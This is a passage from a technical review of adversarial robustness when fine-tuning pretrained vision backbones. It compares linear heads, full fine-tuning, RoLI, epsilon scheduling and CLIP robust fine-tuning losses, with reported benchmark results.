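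The two-feature example shows one reason the condition is loose. The head (1, 0) is safe against the first attacker, even though the features can move a total distance of about 1.0 and the condition allows only 0.5. That total includes the movement of the second feature, which has zero weight in the head. An adversarial head may gain robustness by putting little weight on the directions in which features move most, but S does not measure direction.

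The bound also suggests keeping the head's weights small. With a penalty on large weights, N(W) for the first row of the table fell from 4.4 to 2.1, and the rise in loss fell from 0.74 to 0.46. These drops don't prove that the classifier became harder to fool, because halving every weight also halves N(W) without changing any prediction, with or without an attack. Robust accuracy is a better test of whether the penalty helped.

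The sensitivity S is more useful as a warning sign than as a guarantee. For the ImageNet backbone, S was 1.27 on ImageNet itself, 2.75 on Intel Image and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST, where robust accuracy was zero. In a more controlled test, Nern and colleagues blurred CIFAR-100 images and trained a new head on them. The strongest blur raised S from 0.84 to 1.20 and lowered robust accuracy from 46.8% to 35.5%. S can only be meaningfully compared within one backbone, because multiplying all the backbone's features by ten also multiplies S by ten.

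S is only a rough guide to robust accuracy, even within one backbone. When Nern and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 128×128 pixels instead of 256×256 for the ImageNet backbone, S fell only from 15.7 to 12.7, but robust accuracy rose from 16% to 57%. Clean accuracy fell by six points. When training a head on small images, it is therefore worth trying several input sizes before giving up on the backbone.

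Weaknesses also appear to carry over from pretraining. *Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (2025) found that the vulnerability of ResNet-based backbones on ImageNet correlated strongly with their vulnerability on new tasks with a linear head. Attacking each backbone's ImageNet classifier may therefore help rank candidates, but it can't predict how much robustness a backbone will lose if the images change greatly.

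### Clean and adversarial heads compared

Fan and colleagues made an early direct comparison of clean and adversarial heads in 2021, using four backbones. Three came from contrastive learning, which trains a network to give similar features to altered copies of the same image and different features to different images. Two earlier methods, RoCL and ACL, add attacks to this process. The third, Fan and colleagues' own AdvCL, also uses fine image detail and artificial labels from clustering. The fourth backbone came from ordinary adversarial training with labels.

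The results are for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, under twenty-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255.

| Pretraining | Clean head | Adversarial head | Gain (points) | Full adversarial fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoCL | 39.54% | 43.11% | +3.57 | 51.35% |
| ACL | 42.87% | 45.40% | +2.53 | 52.82% |
| Adversarial training with labels | 44.40% | 46.75% | +2.35 | 49.89% |
| AdvCL | 50.45% | 52.01% | +1.56 | 52.77% |

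The adversarial head helped the weakest backbone about twice as much as the strongest, and it lowered clean accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. The choice of backbone mattered more, since a clean head on AdvCL beat an adversarial head on any other backbone. Much of AdvCL's advantage came from attacking the original image during pretraining instead of its cropped and recoloured copies. In a separate comparison using clean heads, that change raised robust accuracy from 43.51% to 50.19%.

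The PGD results suggest that full fine-tuning adds little to AdvCL with an adversarial head. Under AutoAttack, AdvCL's robust accuracy with a clean head fell to 42.57%, almost the same as the 42.22% for adversarial training with labels. Full adversarial fine-tuning of AdvCL reached 49.77%, which is 7.2 points above the clean head, compared with 2.3 points under PGD. Fan and colleagues reported the adversarial heads only under PGD, so their gains under AutoAttack could differ.

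Later results also show large differences between robust backbones. Ghofrani and Jamshidi (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff and Training Efficiency in Self-Supervised Learning*, put linear heads on adversarially pretrained ResNet-18 backbones and tested them on CIFAR-10 with the same budget. Robust accuracy was 16.81% for a standard contrastive method that uses two crops of each image, 28.49% for a method that uses 16 crops, and 33.34% for a faster version of the 16-crop method. Clean accuracy varied by less than four points.

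Zhao and Bagchi compared adversarial heads with full adversarial fine-tuning on their robust Swin transformer. They report robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at each run's best epoch.

| Dataset | Clean accuracy, head | Clean accuracy, full | Robust at 8/255, head | Robust at 8/255, full | Robust at 4/255, head | Robust at 4/255, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-256 | 85.76% | 76.33% | 53.43% | 50.24% | 71.41% | 64.52% |
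| Stanford Dogs | 88.02% | 65.28% | 34.15% | 24.48% | 68.96% | 39.28% |
| Oxford Flowers | 80.66% | 80.06% | 41.63% | 48.43% | 62.37% | 68.37% |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.51% | 91.51% | 35.19% | 60.08% | 62.70% | 83.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 68.15% | 72.35% | 24.75% | 36.17% | 44.02% | 54.56% |

(The clean accuracies are for the models trained at 8/255.)

A head alone can therefore beat full fine-tuning, as Hua and colleagues also found, but it can fall far behind. The difference probably depends largely on how similar the new task is to pretraining. Stanford Dogs takes its photographs and its 120 breeds from ImageNet, so the backbone had already learned to tell those breeds apart. The head does worst on the CIFAR datasets, whose small images were enlarged to 224×224 pixels. Zhao and Bagchi used AutoAttack on two of the datasets, and the results pointed in the same direction. At 8/255, the head scored 26.3%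 on Stanford Dogs against 20.2% for full fine-tuning, and 32.8% on Oxford Flowers against 43.1%.

### When to stop at the head

Robust accuracy first requires a robust backbone. Partial robustness may not be enough, since Huang and colleagues found that even diffusion features need robust training to be competitive. With a suitable backbone, training the head on clean examples is a quick first test. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, this took 5.6 seconds per epoch, compared with 136 seconds for full adversarial fine-tuning. If the clean-trained head falls short, training a head on one-step adversarial examples can show whether reweighting the features is enough.

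The new task should also be close to the pretraining task, because freezing the features can preserve a poor fit to the new images. With a CIFAR-100 backbone and CIFAR-10 as the new task, Nern and colleagues found that training only the head on clean images kept 42.2% robust accuracy at 8/255, while training the whole network on clean images left 3.9%. With an ImageNet backbone and Fashion-MNIST as the new task, training only the head gave no robustness even at 1/255, while training the whole network reached 63.5%.

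Having few labels is a weaker reason to train only the head. A head has fewer weights to fit than the full model, and Shafahi and colleagues found that heads trained on clean images did better than adversarial fine-tuning when each class had very few images. But Zhao and Bagchi had only 2,040 training images from Oxford Flowers, about 20 per class, and full fine-tuning still had the higher robust accuracy. With that many labels, both methods are worth trying.

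Training only the head is easier to justify when one backbone has to serve many tasks. Each new task adds only a small head, a single run of the backbone can supply features to every head, and one round of robust pretraining serves all the tasks. Kumano's theorem covers an idealised version of this arrangement.

Attackers can also target a public backbone that many models share. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, describe attacks that disturb a backbone's features without knowledge of the later task and still work after the user has fine-tuned the model. One existing defence, Gen-AF, raised robust accuracy from 35.58% to 62.28% but lowered clean accuracy from 81.99% to 68.69%, and it must be tuned again for each task.

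Lei and colleagues propose doing the adversarial tuning once and reusing the result. Their system, ZePAD, combines two adversarially fine-tuned backbones with a third trained on clean local data, gives each its own head, and uses the heads' confidence to decide between them. The third backbone is meant to protect clean accuracy, but ZePAD must store and run three backbones instead of one. Its threat model assumes that the attacker builds adversarial examples from the public backbone. An attacker with access to the finished classifier could compute gradients through all three backbones and their heads, which is a harder test.

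## Adversarially fine-tuning the whole network

Updating the whole network can repair features that would leave any head vulnerable to attack, but it can also ruin features that were already good. Much of this damage happens early in training. Training the head before the rest of the network helps reduce it if the backbone is already robust. For an ordinary backbone, it helps to start with clean images and gradually strengthen the attack.

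### How a random head distorts good features

A new task usually needs a new head, which normally starts with random weights. This affects the backbone because its gradients arrive through the head. For a linear head W with cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to an image's features is

Wᵀ(p − y)

where p is the vector of predicted class probabilities and y has a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere. At the start, W is random and the prediction errors p − y are large. The first updates therefore push the features hard in arbitrary directions.

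Kumar and colleagues showed that this can cause lasting harm even when the training loss reaches zero. To apply their argument to a small example, suppose the correct output is x₁ + x₂, and the backbone computes one feature, b₁x₁ + b₂x₂, with the ideal values b₁ = b₂ = 1. The head multiplies this feature by v, which starts at 0. In every training example, x₂ is 0.

Linear probing leaves the feature alone and raises v to 1, which gives the right output for every input. Full fine-tuning changes v and b₁ together, but b₂ gets no gradient because x₂ is always 0 in the training data. With very small steps, b₁² − v² stays at its initial value of 1, so training ends at v ≈ 0.79 and b₁ ≈ 1.27. Their product is 1, so the model fits the training examples perfectly. But for the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, the output is 0.79 instead of 1. Stopping early doesn't help, since v never reaches 1 during training.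 If v starts at 1, the gradients are zero and the feature stays intact.

Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for two-layer linear networks that minimise squared error. With perfect pretrained features, full fine-tuning satisfies the following bound at every moment of training:

√L_new ≥ √σ · (c / √k) · min(φ, φ²/‖w*‖) / (1 + ‖w*‖)²

L_new is the error on inputs from a new distribution, k is the number of features, and w* is the correct function. The initial head v₀ enters through φ² = |(v₀·v*)² − (v*·v*)²|, where v* is the best head. The value σ measures how much the new inputs vary in their least variable direction, and c measures how much the pretrained features rely on directions missing from the training data. If σ and c are positive, fine-tuning from a badly aligned head always leaves some error, whereas linear probing leaves none.

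The remedy is to train the head first and then fine-tune the whole network. Kumar and colleagues tested this on clean images, using six ordinary test sets and ten whose images differed from the training data, such as photographs for a model trained on sketches.

| Training | Average accuracy, familiar kind of image | Average accuracy, unfamiliar kind of image |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 82.9% | 66.2% |
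| Full fine-tuning from a random head | 85.1% | 59.3% |
| Linear probing, then full fine-tuning | 85.7% | 68.9% |

Training the head before fine-tuning the whole network added 9.6 points of accuracy on unfamiliar images but only 0.6 on familiar ones. On one dataset of animal photographs, it also reduced how far the features moved by a factor of nearly 20. Full fine-tuning was still less accurate than linear probing on unfamiliar images (61.3% against 67.1%), even when the researchers used those images to decide when to stop training.

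None of these tests involved an attacker, but there are two reasons to expect a similar problem in adversarial training. First, robust features are learned from far more images than most new tasks have, so training on a small dataset can damage them without providing enough information to rebuild them. Second, the attack depends on the head, which starts with random weights. Early in training, PGD finds perturbations that raise the loss of this random head, and the backbone learns to resist them even though the final classifier may have quite different weaknesses.

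Training the head for too long may also keep the features from adapting much. Ren, Guo and colleagues point out in *How to Prepare your Task-head for Finetuning* that a fully converged head can leave the backbone with almost no gradient. This matters most when the head already fits the training data, but under attack, a head on frozen features usually still has a large loss that the backbone can reduce.

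### Six ways to fine-tune, with and without a robust backbone

Hua and colleagues compared six choices of which weights to train. Each method trains the head, and five train something else as well:

- **Full fine-tuning** updates every weight.
- **Adapter** inserts small trainable modules into every layer.
- **LoRA** adds the product of two small matrices to some of the frozen weight matrices.
- **Bias** updates only the constants that the layers add to their outputs.
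- **Visual prompt tuning** adds ten trainable vectors to the input of each attention layer.
- **Linear** leaves the backbone alone, which makes it adversarial linear probing.

All six used seven-step PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The robust backbones had trained on ImageNet with a budget of 4/255. For the Swin transformer, Hua and colleagues measured the following robust accuracies under ten-step PGD:

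| Method | CIFAR-10, ordinary backbone | CIFAR-10, robust backbone | Caltech-256, ordinary backbone | Caltech-256, robust backbone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 51.79% | 59.12% | 34.77% | 49.13% |
| Adapter | 32.83% | 55.70% | 10.27% | 52.73% |
| LoRA | 47.67% | 56.88% | 0.28% | 50.25% |
| Bias | 35.02% | 56.94% | 1.44% | 52.43% |
| Visual prompt tuning | 35.12% | 57.38% | 18.36% | 53.07% |
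| Linear | 1.62% | 37.30% | 0.60% | 54.47% |

With an ordinary backbone, full fine-tuning is the best method on both datasets. With a robust backbone, it is still the best on CIFAR-10 but the worst on Caltech-256, where the linear head is best. Some of the low scores come from models that failed to learn the task at all. For example, LoRA on an ordinary backbone reached 0.29% clean accuracy on Caltech-256, which is about what random guessing gives with 257 classes.

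In these tests, a larger pretraining dataset did not make up for a lack of robustness. After full fine-tuning on Caltech-256, a CLIP vision transformer reached 5.29%, compared with 25.91% for one with ordinary ImageNet pretraining and 36.68% for a robust one. On CIFAR-10, though, the ordinary ImageNet transformer came within 1.2 points of the robust one.

To see where the robustness came from, Hua and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning on clean images. On Caltech-256, the robust Swin backbone had a robust accuracy of 47.10% when only a linear head was trained, but 0.16% after full fine-tuning. Nearly all of the linear head's robustness therefore came from pretraining. Full fine-tuning on clean images removed almost all of that robustness, so the fully fine-tuned model needed adversarial training to regain it.

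This suggests a way to predict when a head is enough. Hua and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning on clean images, using the relative difference

(accuracy of linear probing − accuracy of full fine-tuning) / accuracy of full fine-tuning

and computed the same ratio for robust accuracy after adversarial training. For the Swin transformer, the clean ratio was −3% on Caltech-256 and −8% on CIFAR-10, and the robust ratios were +11% and −37%. Across 51 models and five datasets, the correlation between the two ratios was 0.896. Many of the plotted points share a model, and there were only five datasets, so the exact figure means little. But the clean comparison is cheap, and a ratio near or above zero is a good reason to try a head alone.

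### Robust Linear Initialization

Robust Linear Initialization (RoLI) combines the linear head's ability to preserve robustness with the ability of further fine-tuning to adapt the features. It has three steps:

1. Put a random linear head on a robust backbone and freeze the backbone.
2. Train the head on adversarial examples made against the complete network.
3. Unfreeze the weights that the chosen method trains, and continue adversarial training from this head. Any adapter or LoRA modules start at zero, so that they do not alter the features before training begins.

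The third step also uses a lower learning rate. On four datasets in the supplementary experiments, the best rate for full fine-tuning after RoLI was a fifth of the best rate with a random head. On Stanford Dogs, it was a tenth.

The results below are for full fine-tuning of the robust Swin transformer. CUB-200 is a dataset of 200 bird species.

| Dataset | Clean, random head | Clean, RoLI | Robust, random head | Robust, RoLI | Robust, adversarial head alone |
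|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.02% | 94.18% | 59.12% | 60.85% | 37.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.36% | 76.25% | 35.62% | 37.38% | 25.46% |
| Caltech-256 | 77.35% | 83.78% | 49.13% | 55.42% | 54.47% |
| CUB-200 | 70.83% | 74.28% | 31.55% | 32.03% | 24.56% |
| Stanford Dogs | 65.85% | 91.55% | 24.79% | 45.57% | 45.45% |
| Average | 76.28% | 84.01% | 40.04% | 46.25% | 37.45% |

RoLI raised average robust accuracy by 6.2 points, but the gain falls to 2.6 points without Stanford Dogs. On that dataset, the second stage barely improved on training the head alone, and clean accuracy was identical before and after it. The benefit there came from keeping features that full fine-tuning from a random head would have damaged.

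RoLI raised clean accuracy by 3.88 points and robust accuracy by 2.44 points on average across full fine-tuning, Adapter, LoRA and Bias. But on CUB-200, it lowered robust accuracy from 29.88% to 25.70% with Bias and from 29.65% to 26.77% with LoRA. The linear head performed poorly on this dataset, and methods that train only a small share of the weights may have had trouble recovering from that start.

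The gain for full fine-tuning held under AutoAttack, where average robust accuracy rose from 48.3% to 57.0% with budgets of 8/255 for the CIFAR datasets and 4/255 for the others. On Stanford Dogs at 8/255, full fine-tuning after RoLI scored 30.9%, the same as the head alone, while LoRA after RoLI reached 38.4%. Updating a small share of the weights can therefore be better than updating them all when a task is close to the pretraining data.

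Starting full fine-tuning from a head trained on clean images gives part of the benefit of an adversarially trained head, with much less computation. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy after full fine-tuning was 49.13% with a random initial head, 52.85% with a clean-trained head and 55.42% with an adversarially trained head. On CIFAR-10, the figures were 59.12%, 59.34% and 60.85%. The clean-trained head thus provided 59% of the adversarially trained head's gain over a random head on Caltech-256, but only 13% on CIFAR-10.

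### One attack step or many

RoLI runs adversarial training twice, and generating the attacks takes most of the training time. Zhao and Bagchi tested whether the one-step fast gradient sign method (FGSM) could replace seven-step PGD in either stage. They used a robust Swin transformer on Stanford Dogs and measured robust accuracy with ten-step PGD.

| Attack for the head | Attack for the whole network | Robust at 4/255 | Robust at 8/255 | Total time at 8/255 |
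|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | PGD | 64.64% | 36.56% | 749 minutes |
| PGD | FGSM | 64.63% | 35.47% | 465 minutes |
| FGSM | PGD | 65.73% | 37.35% | 466 minutes |
| FGSM | FGSM | 64.56% | 35.34% | 182 minutes |

Using PGD in both stages gained only 0.08 points at 4/255 and 1.22 points at 8/255 over using FGSM in both, and took about 4.1 times as long. The best combination used FGSM for the head and PGD for the whole network. Its lead of about one point comes from a single dataset and may be due to chance, but there is little sign that the head needs PGD.

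RoLI looks weaker against Zhao and Bagchi's other results on Stanford Dogs. At 4/255, an adversarial head alone reached 68.96% robust accuracy, and fine-tuning the whole network afterwards lowered this by more than three points in every combination. At 8/255, the head alone scored 34.15%, and fine-tuning the whole network helped. However, training only the head and the bias terms, starting from a random head, scored 37.18%, about the same as the best version of RoLI. The head-only model should therefore remain a candidate until the final model is chosen.

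At these budgets, Zhao and Bagchi saw no catastrophic overfitting, the sudden loss of robustness to PGD that one-step training can cause. Methods that prevent it when training from scratch, such as random starting points or a penalty that aligns gradients, did not help at 8/255, and the penalty took 51% more time. An occasional PGD test on validation images is a sufficient safeguard at standard budgets because it shows whether the problem has started.

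### When the network barely learns the task

RoLI depends on robust features, which an ordinary backbone lacks. Hua and colleagues' adversarially trained heads on ordinary backbones stayed below 2% robust accuracy on both datasets, so they would be a poor starting point. Full fine-tuning can work, but sometimes the network hardly learns the new task.

Adversarial fine-tuning leaves clean accuracy well below that of standard fine-tuning, sometimes close to chance, which Ngnawé and colleagues call suboptimal transfer. In their first tests, with an ordinary Swin transformer and an ordinary vision transformer on five datasets, a perturbation budget of only 1/255 lowered clean accuracy by up to 14 points, and a budget of 4/255 lowered it by at least 10. The drop was largest on tasks with very similar classes, especially FGVC-Aircraft, which has 100 variants of aircraft.

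In standard fine-tuning, validation accuracy rises from the first epoch, but when adversarial fine-tuning fails, the rise starts late. With attacks at 4/255, validation accuracy first passed 5% around epoch 10 on Caltech-256, epoch 25 on Stanford Cars and after epoch 30 on Aircraft, out of 50 epochs. Longer delays went with lower final accuracy (correlation above 90%). On Cars, the clean and adversarial losses were nearly equal during the delay, which suggests that the network's scores barely depended on the image.

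Epsilon-Scheduling, their remedy, changes the budget during training. If the target budget is ε_g, the budget at epoch t is α(t)ε_g, where

- α(t) = 0 for t < T₁
- α(t) = (t − T₁) / (T₂ − T₁) for T₁ ≤ t < T₂
- α(t) = 1 for t ≥ T₂

Ngnawé and colleagues set T₁ = 12 and T₂ = 37 for runs of 50 epochs. The network trains on clean images for the first 12 epochs, which gives the head and the backbone time to learn the classes before the attack becomes strong. With a target of 8/255, the budget is 8/25 of the target, or about 2.6/255, at epoch 20 and reaches 8/255 at epoch 37.

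They also proposed a measure called expected robustness, which averages accuracy over all budgets from zero to the target:

Acc[0, ε_g] = (1/ε_g) ∫ Acc(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε = ε_g

In practice, they measured accuracy at steps of 1/255 and joined the points with straight lines. If accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, 60%, 50% and 40% as the budget rises from 0 to 4/255, expected robustness is 60%. The measure suits settings where many inputs are clean or only slightly altered. For a determined attacker, who would use the whole budget every time, the relevant measure is the accuracy at ε_g.

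The main experiments covered five datasets and six ordinary backbones, two from CLIP and four pretrained with labels. The next table gives averages over the six backbones at a target of 4/255, calculated from the individual results. Training used seven attack steps and testing used ten.

| Dataset | Clean, fixed ε | Clean, schedule | Robust, fixed ε | Robust, schedule | Expected robustness, fixed ε | Expected robustness, schedule |
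|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 6.4% | 69.2% | 3.5% | 29.8% | 4.7% | 49.7% |
| Caltech-256 | 65.4% | 81.0% | 43.0% | 48.9% | 54.3% | 65.7% |
| Stanford Cars | 25.7% | 82.4% | 14.2% | 45.3% | 20.0% | 65.3% |
| CUB-200 | 47.2% | 77.4% | 23.6% | 34.6% | 35.1% | 56.6% |
| Stanford Dogs | 46.0% | 70.8% | 18.8% | 21.5% | 32.0% | 45.6% |

The schedule raised clean accuracy and expected robustness in all 30 combinations. A fixed ε gave higher robust accuracy at the full budget in nine of them, including all four label-pretrained backbones on Stanford Dogs. The schedule still raised average robust accuracy on that dataset, but only because the fixed ε failed so badly on the CLIP backbones.

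At 8/255, clean accuracy and expected robustness again rose in every case. Robust accuracy rose in 27 of the 30 cases according to the published table, although the text gives 28, and one of the exceptions is almost a tie. Robust accuracy rose most where it had been close to zero. For the CLIP version of ConvNeXt on Stanford Cars, it went from 1.1% to 55.2%. AutoAttack lowered the scheduled Swin models' robust accuracy on Aircraft and Cars by at most 1.2 points, so the gains on those two datasets do not come from a weak test.

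Increasing the attack budget gradually is essential. When the Swin transformer switched directly from clean images to a budget of 4/255 at epoch 12 on Stanford Cars, clean accuracy collapsed and ended at 1.9%. Increasing the budget steadily over all 50 epochs gave nearly as much expected robustness as the standard schedule. Choosing a random budget for each epoch often failed, because strong attacks could still come early.

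The standard settings are not always the best. For Swin on Cars at 4/255, they gave 84.7% clean accuracy and 43.2% robust accuracy. Starting the budget increase at epoch 5 and finishing at epoch 25 gave 81.1% and 48.6%. A schedule that reaches the full budget sooner is worth trying if robustness at that budget is the main goal.

The schedule is harder to justify with robust backbones, where it raised clean accuracy but usually lowered robust accuracy at the full budget, because the clean phase can damage robust features. For a robust ConvNeXt on Aircraft at 8/255, clean accuracy rose from 74.7% to 78.0% while robust accuracy fell from 48.0% to 36.5%. The schedule also does not remove the advantage of a robust backbone. An ordinary ConvNeXt with the schedule had about the same clean accuracy as the robust one with a fixed budget (75.0% versus 74.7%), but much lower robust accuracy (28.8% versus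 48.0%).

### Robust overfitting

After a network has learned the task well, it can lose robustness on test images even as its training loss keeps falling. This is called robust overfitting. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that it is common when networks are trained from scratch, and that it often begins soon after the learning rate first drops.

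On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% and ended at 48.6%. On ImageNet with a budget of 4/255, it fell from 37.3% to 14.5%. Neither a smoother learning rate schedule nor the TRADES loss prevented the decline. This decline, called robust overfitting, differs from catastrophic overfitting in that it is usually gradual and also occurs with many-step attacks.

The simplest remedy is to keep the best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues found that ordinary adversarial training with early stopping reached a robust error of 43.2%, matching the 43.4% reported for TRADES. Standard regularisation and image augmentation, such as blanking out patches, did no better than early stopping. Semi-supervised learning with additional data could do better at some checkpoints, but its results varied widely between epochs. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set inflates the final score,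 so the choice requires a separate validation set.

Fine-tuning seems to cause less overfitting. In *TWINS*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a robust ResNet-50 and found that robust accuracy fell from its peak by 2.4 points on CIFAR-10, 2.9 on CIFAR-100 and 0.5 to 1.4 on three other datasets. Ngnawé and colleagues saw so little overfitting that they reported results from their final checkpoints. RoLI may also reduce overfitting. When Hua and colleagues tested Adapter on Stanford Dogs, the validation loss rose with a randomly initialized head but kept falling with RoLI, perhaps because RoLI allowed a lower learning rate.

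### Lost pretrained knowledge

Fine-tuning can also destroy good pretrained features while training seems to go well. One warning sign is that the fine-tuned network has lower clean accuracy than a linear head on the original features. On Stanford Dogs, Hua and colleagues' full fine-tuning from a random head reached 65.85% clean accuracy, while the adversarial head alone reached 91.55%. Accuracy may also fall on tasks outside the fine-tuning data, which matters if the same backbone is used for them.

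Several older methods tried to keep what the network had learned in pretraining. TWINS uses two copies of the network that share their weights but differ in batch normalisation. One copy uses the means and variances from robust pretraining, the other uses those of the current batch, and each trains on half of the adversarial images. Only the second copy makes the final predictions. Compared with ordinary adversarial fine-tuning, TWINS raised clean accuracy by 2.18 points and robust accuracy by 1.21 points on average over five datasets, and reduced robust overfitting on all five. The method needs batch normalisation, so it cannot be applied directly to most transformers.

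Liu and colleagues also tested a penalty on changes to the features during adversarial fine-tuning, similar to the one Shafahi and colleagues used with clean images. The penalty improved neither clean nor robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. On Caltech-256, it slightly raised clean accuracy but lowered robust accuracy. Liu and colleagues suspect that the penalty was too strong and prevented the network from learning the new task.

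Xu, Zhang and Kankanhalli (2023), in *AutoLoRa*, traced part of the difficulty to a conflict between the clean and adversarial losses, whose gradients were often nearly perpendicular and sometimes opposed. AutoLoRa sends clean images through an additional low-rank branch, so that only adversarial images update the backbone directly. The branch's predictions on clean images then serve as targets for the backbone, and the branch is not needed after training. When robust validation accuracy stops improving, the method halves the learning rate and returns to the best checkpoint.

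Hua and colleagues reported higher accuracy for RoLI than for TWINS or AutoLoRa, but RoLI used a Swin transformer and the other two used ResNet-50. Even full fine-tuning of Swin from a random head had higher average robust accuracy than TWINS or AutoLoRa, so the comparison mostly doesn't separate the effect of the method from that of the network.

*Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces Gen-AF, which trains the backbone with a very small learning rate and the head with a normal one. A penalty preserves the relative positions of clean images in feature space. Gen-AF then freezes all but the layers that matter least for robustness and trains those layers on clean images. It assumes the same limited attacker as ZePAD, so its robust accuracies are not comparable with those under PGD on the complete network.

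Penalties can still help when the backbone must stay general. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) found that constraining CLIP's scores and features during adversarial fine-tuning improved its performance on data outside the fine-tuning set. For a classifier with only one task, training the head first and using a low learning rate is simpler to try first.

### A recipe for the second stage

1. **Set up the checks.** Keep a validation set apart from the test set. After every epoch, measure clean accuracy and accuracy under PGD at the full target budget, even if training uses FGSM or a smaller budget.
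2. **Train a clean linear head.** Its accuracy is a reference point for damage to the features. If compute allows, fine-tune the whole network on clean images too, as a separate run, and compare the two.
3. **With a robust backbone, train the head adversarially.** FGSM is normally enough at budgets up to 8/255. Save this model as a candidate for final use.
4. **Continue from that head with the backbone unfrozen.** Start with a learning rate between a tenth and a fifth of the usual one for full fine-tuning. Use PGD if time allows. If the clean head did almost as well as clean full fine-tuning, also try training only the biases, adapters or LoRA modules.
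5. **With an ordinary backbone, skip the adversarial head and fine-tune everything on a schedule.** Use clean images for the first quarter of training, raise the budget steadily until three quarters of the way through, and then hold it. If clean accuracy is high but robust accuracy is low, reach the full budget earlier. If clean accuracy collapses, make the increase more gradual.
6. **Choose the checkpoint by validation accuracy under PGD.** Include the head-only model in the comparison, and reject any checkpoint whose clean accuracy is too low for its intended use. Run AutoAttack on the test set only after making this choice.

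## Image–text models: a new classification objective or the original one

A second stage with only a classification loss is riskier when the finished model must also recognise classes missing from the training labels. CLIP is the main example, because its inherited classifier works for any class someone can name. Adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet labels makes CLIP far more robust but considerably reduces its accuracy on other datasets. Methods that stay closer to the original model or its original training task usually lose less accuracy.

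### CLIP's inherited classifier

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which both produce vectors in the same space. Its pretraining used 400 million images with captions from the web and taught the encoders to give matching images and captions similar vectors. To build a classifier, one writes a sentence such as "a photo of a dog" for each class and lets the text encoder turn these sentences into vectors t₁, …, t_K. The score of class k for image x is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

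s_k = cos( f(x), t_k )

p_k = exp(s_k / τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ / τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the probabilities. For example, if an image has similarities of 0.28 to "dog", 0.25 to "cat" and 0.20 to "car", a temperature of 0.01 gives "dog" a probability of 95%.

The image encoder is the backbone, and the text vectors act as the weights of a linear head. A new list of class names produces a new head, so the head needs no training. Classifying a dataset without training on its labels is called zero-shot classification. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* tested the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP, a vision transformer that divides images into 32-pixel patches, on 14 datasets. The model's average accuracy was 62.03% on clean images and 0.05% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of only 1/255.

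Fine-tuning can damage this classifier even without adversarial examples. Fu, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable*, fine-tuned CLIP on clean images from Tiny ImageNet. Clean accuracy rose from 56.06% to 58.59% on that dataset but fell from 59.88% to 54.76% on average over 16 datasets, a loss that testing only on Tiny ImageNet would have missed.

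### Losses for adversarial fine-tuning

The methods below all update the image encoder and leave the text encoder unchanged. They differ in the training objective they apply to PGD-altered images.

**TeCoA** (text-guided contrastive adversarial training), which Mao and colleagues proposed in 2023, is ordinary adversarial training of the inherited classifier. For an attacked image x′ with correct class y, the loss is

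L_TeCoA = −log p_y(x′)

where the probabilities run over the classes of the training set, usually the 1,000 classes of ImageNet.

Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, identified two problems with this loss. First, it depends only on the text vectors of the training classes. If those classes are just cats and dogs, the loss depends only on the difference between an image's similarities to the two text vectors. Training can then shift image vectors in any direction that leaves this difference unchanged, even one that separates oaks from pines. Using a thousand classes restricts the shifts much more but still gives some distinctions little protection. Second, cosine similarity ignores the length of the image vector, so training can change the length freely. This doesn't affect zero-shot classification, but it matters for systems that use the full vector.

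**FARE** (fine-tuning for adversarially robust embeddings), Schlarmann and colleagues' alternative, has no classification loss. If f₀ is the original encoder, it minimises

L_FARE = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖ f(x + δ) − f₀(x) ‖₂²

PGD searches for the perturbation that moves the image's features furthest from their clean values, and training teaches the model to move them back toward those values. This needs neither labels nor captions. Schlarmann and colleagues proved that if an image's features move by a distance d, the image's cosine similarity to any text changes by at most 2d/‖f₀(x)‖. For a feature vector of length 10 that moves by 0.5, the limit is 0.1. The bound holds for every possible class name, but it is too loose to guarantee the prediction in the earlier example, where "dog" beat "cat" by only 0.03.

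In *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proposed **PMG-AFT**, which combines TeCoA's classification loss with two penalties. One applies when the fine-tuned and original models give different class probabilities for the attacked image, and the other when the fine-tuned model gives different probabilities for the attacked and clean images. After training on Tiny ImageNet, PMG-AFT improved on TeCoA by an average of 4.99 points in robust accuracy and 8.72 in clean accuracy.

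**AdvFLYP**, from April 2026, goes back to CLIP's pretraining task. Each batch contains N images with their captions. If sᵢⱼ is the similarity between attacked image i and caption j, the loss is

L_AdvFLYP = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first term rewards picking the right caption for each image, and the second rewards picking the right image for each caption. PGD perturbs all the images in the batch together to raise this loss. A regularised version also penalises changes in the features and matching probabilities relative to both the original model and the clean images.

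### Training classes and unseen classes

Schlarmann and colleagues compared TeCoA and FARE using a larger CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14. Both were trained on ImageNet images, though FARE did not use the labels. They tested both methods on ImageNet and 13 other datasets, using two of AutoAttack's four attacks at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255.

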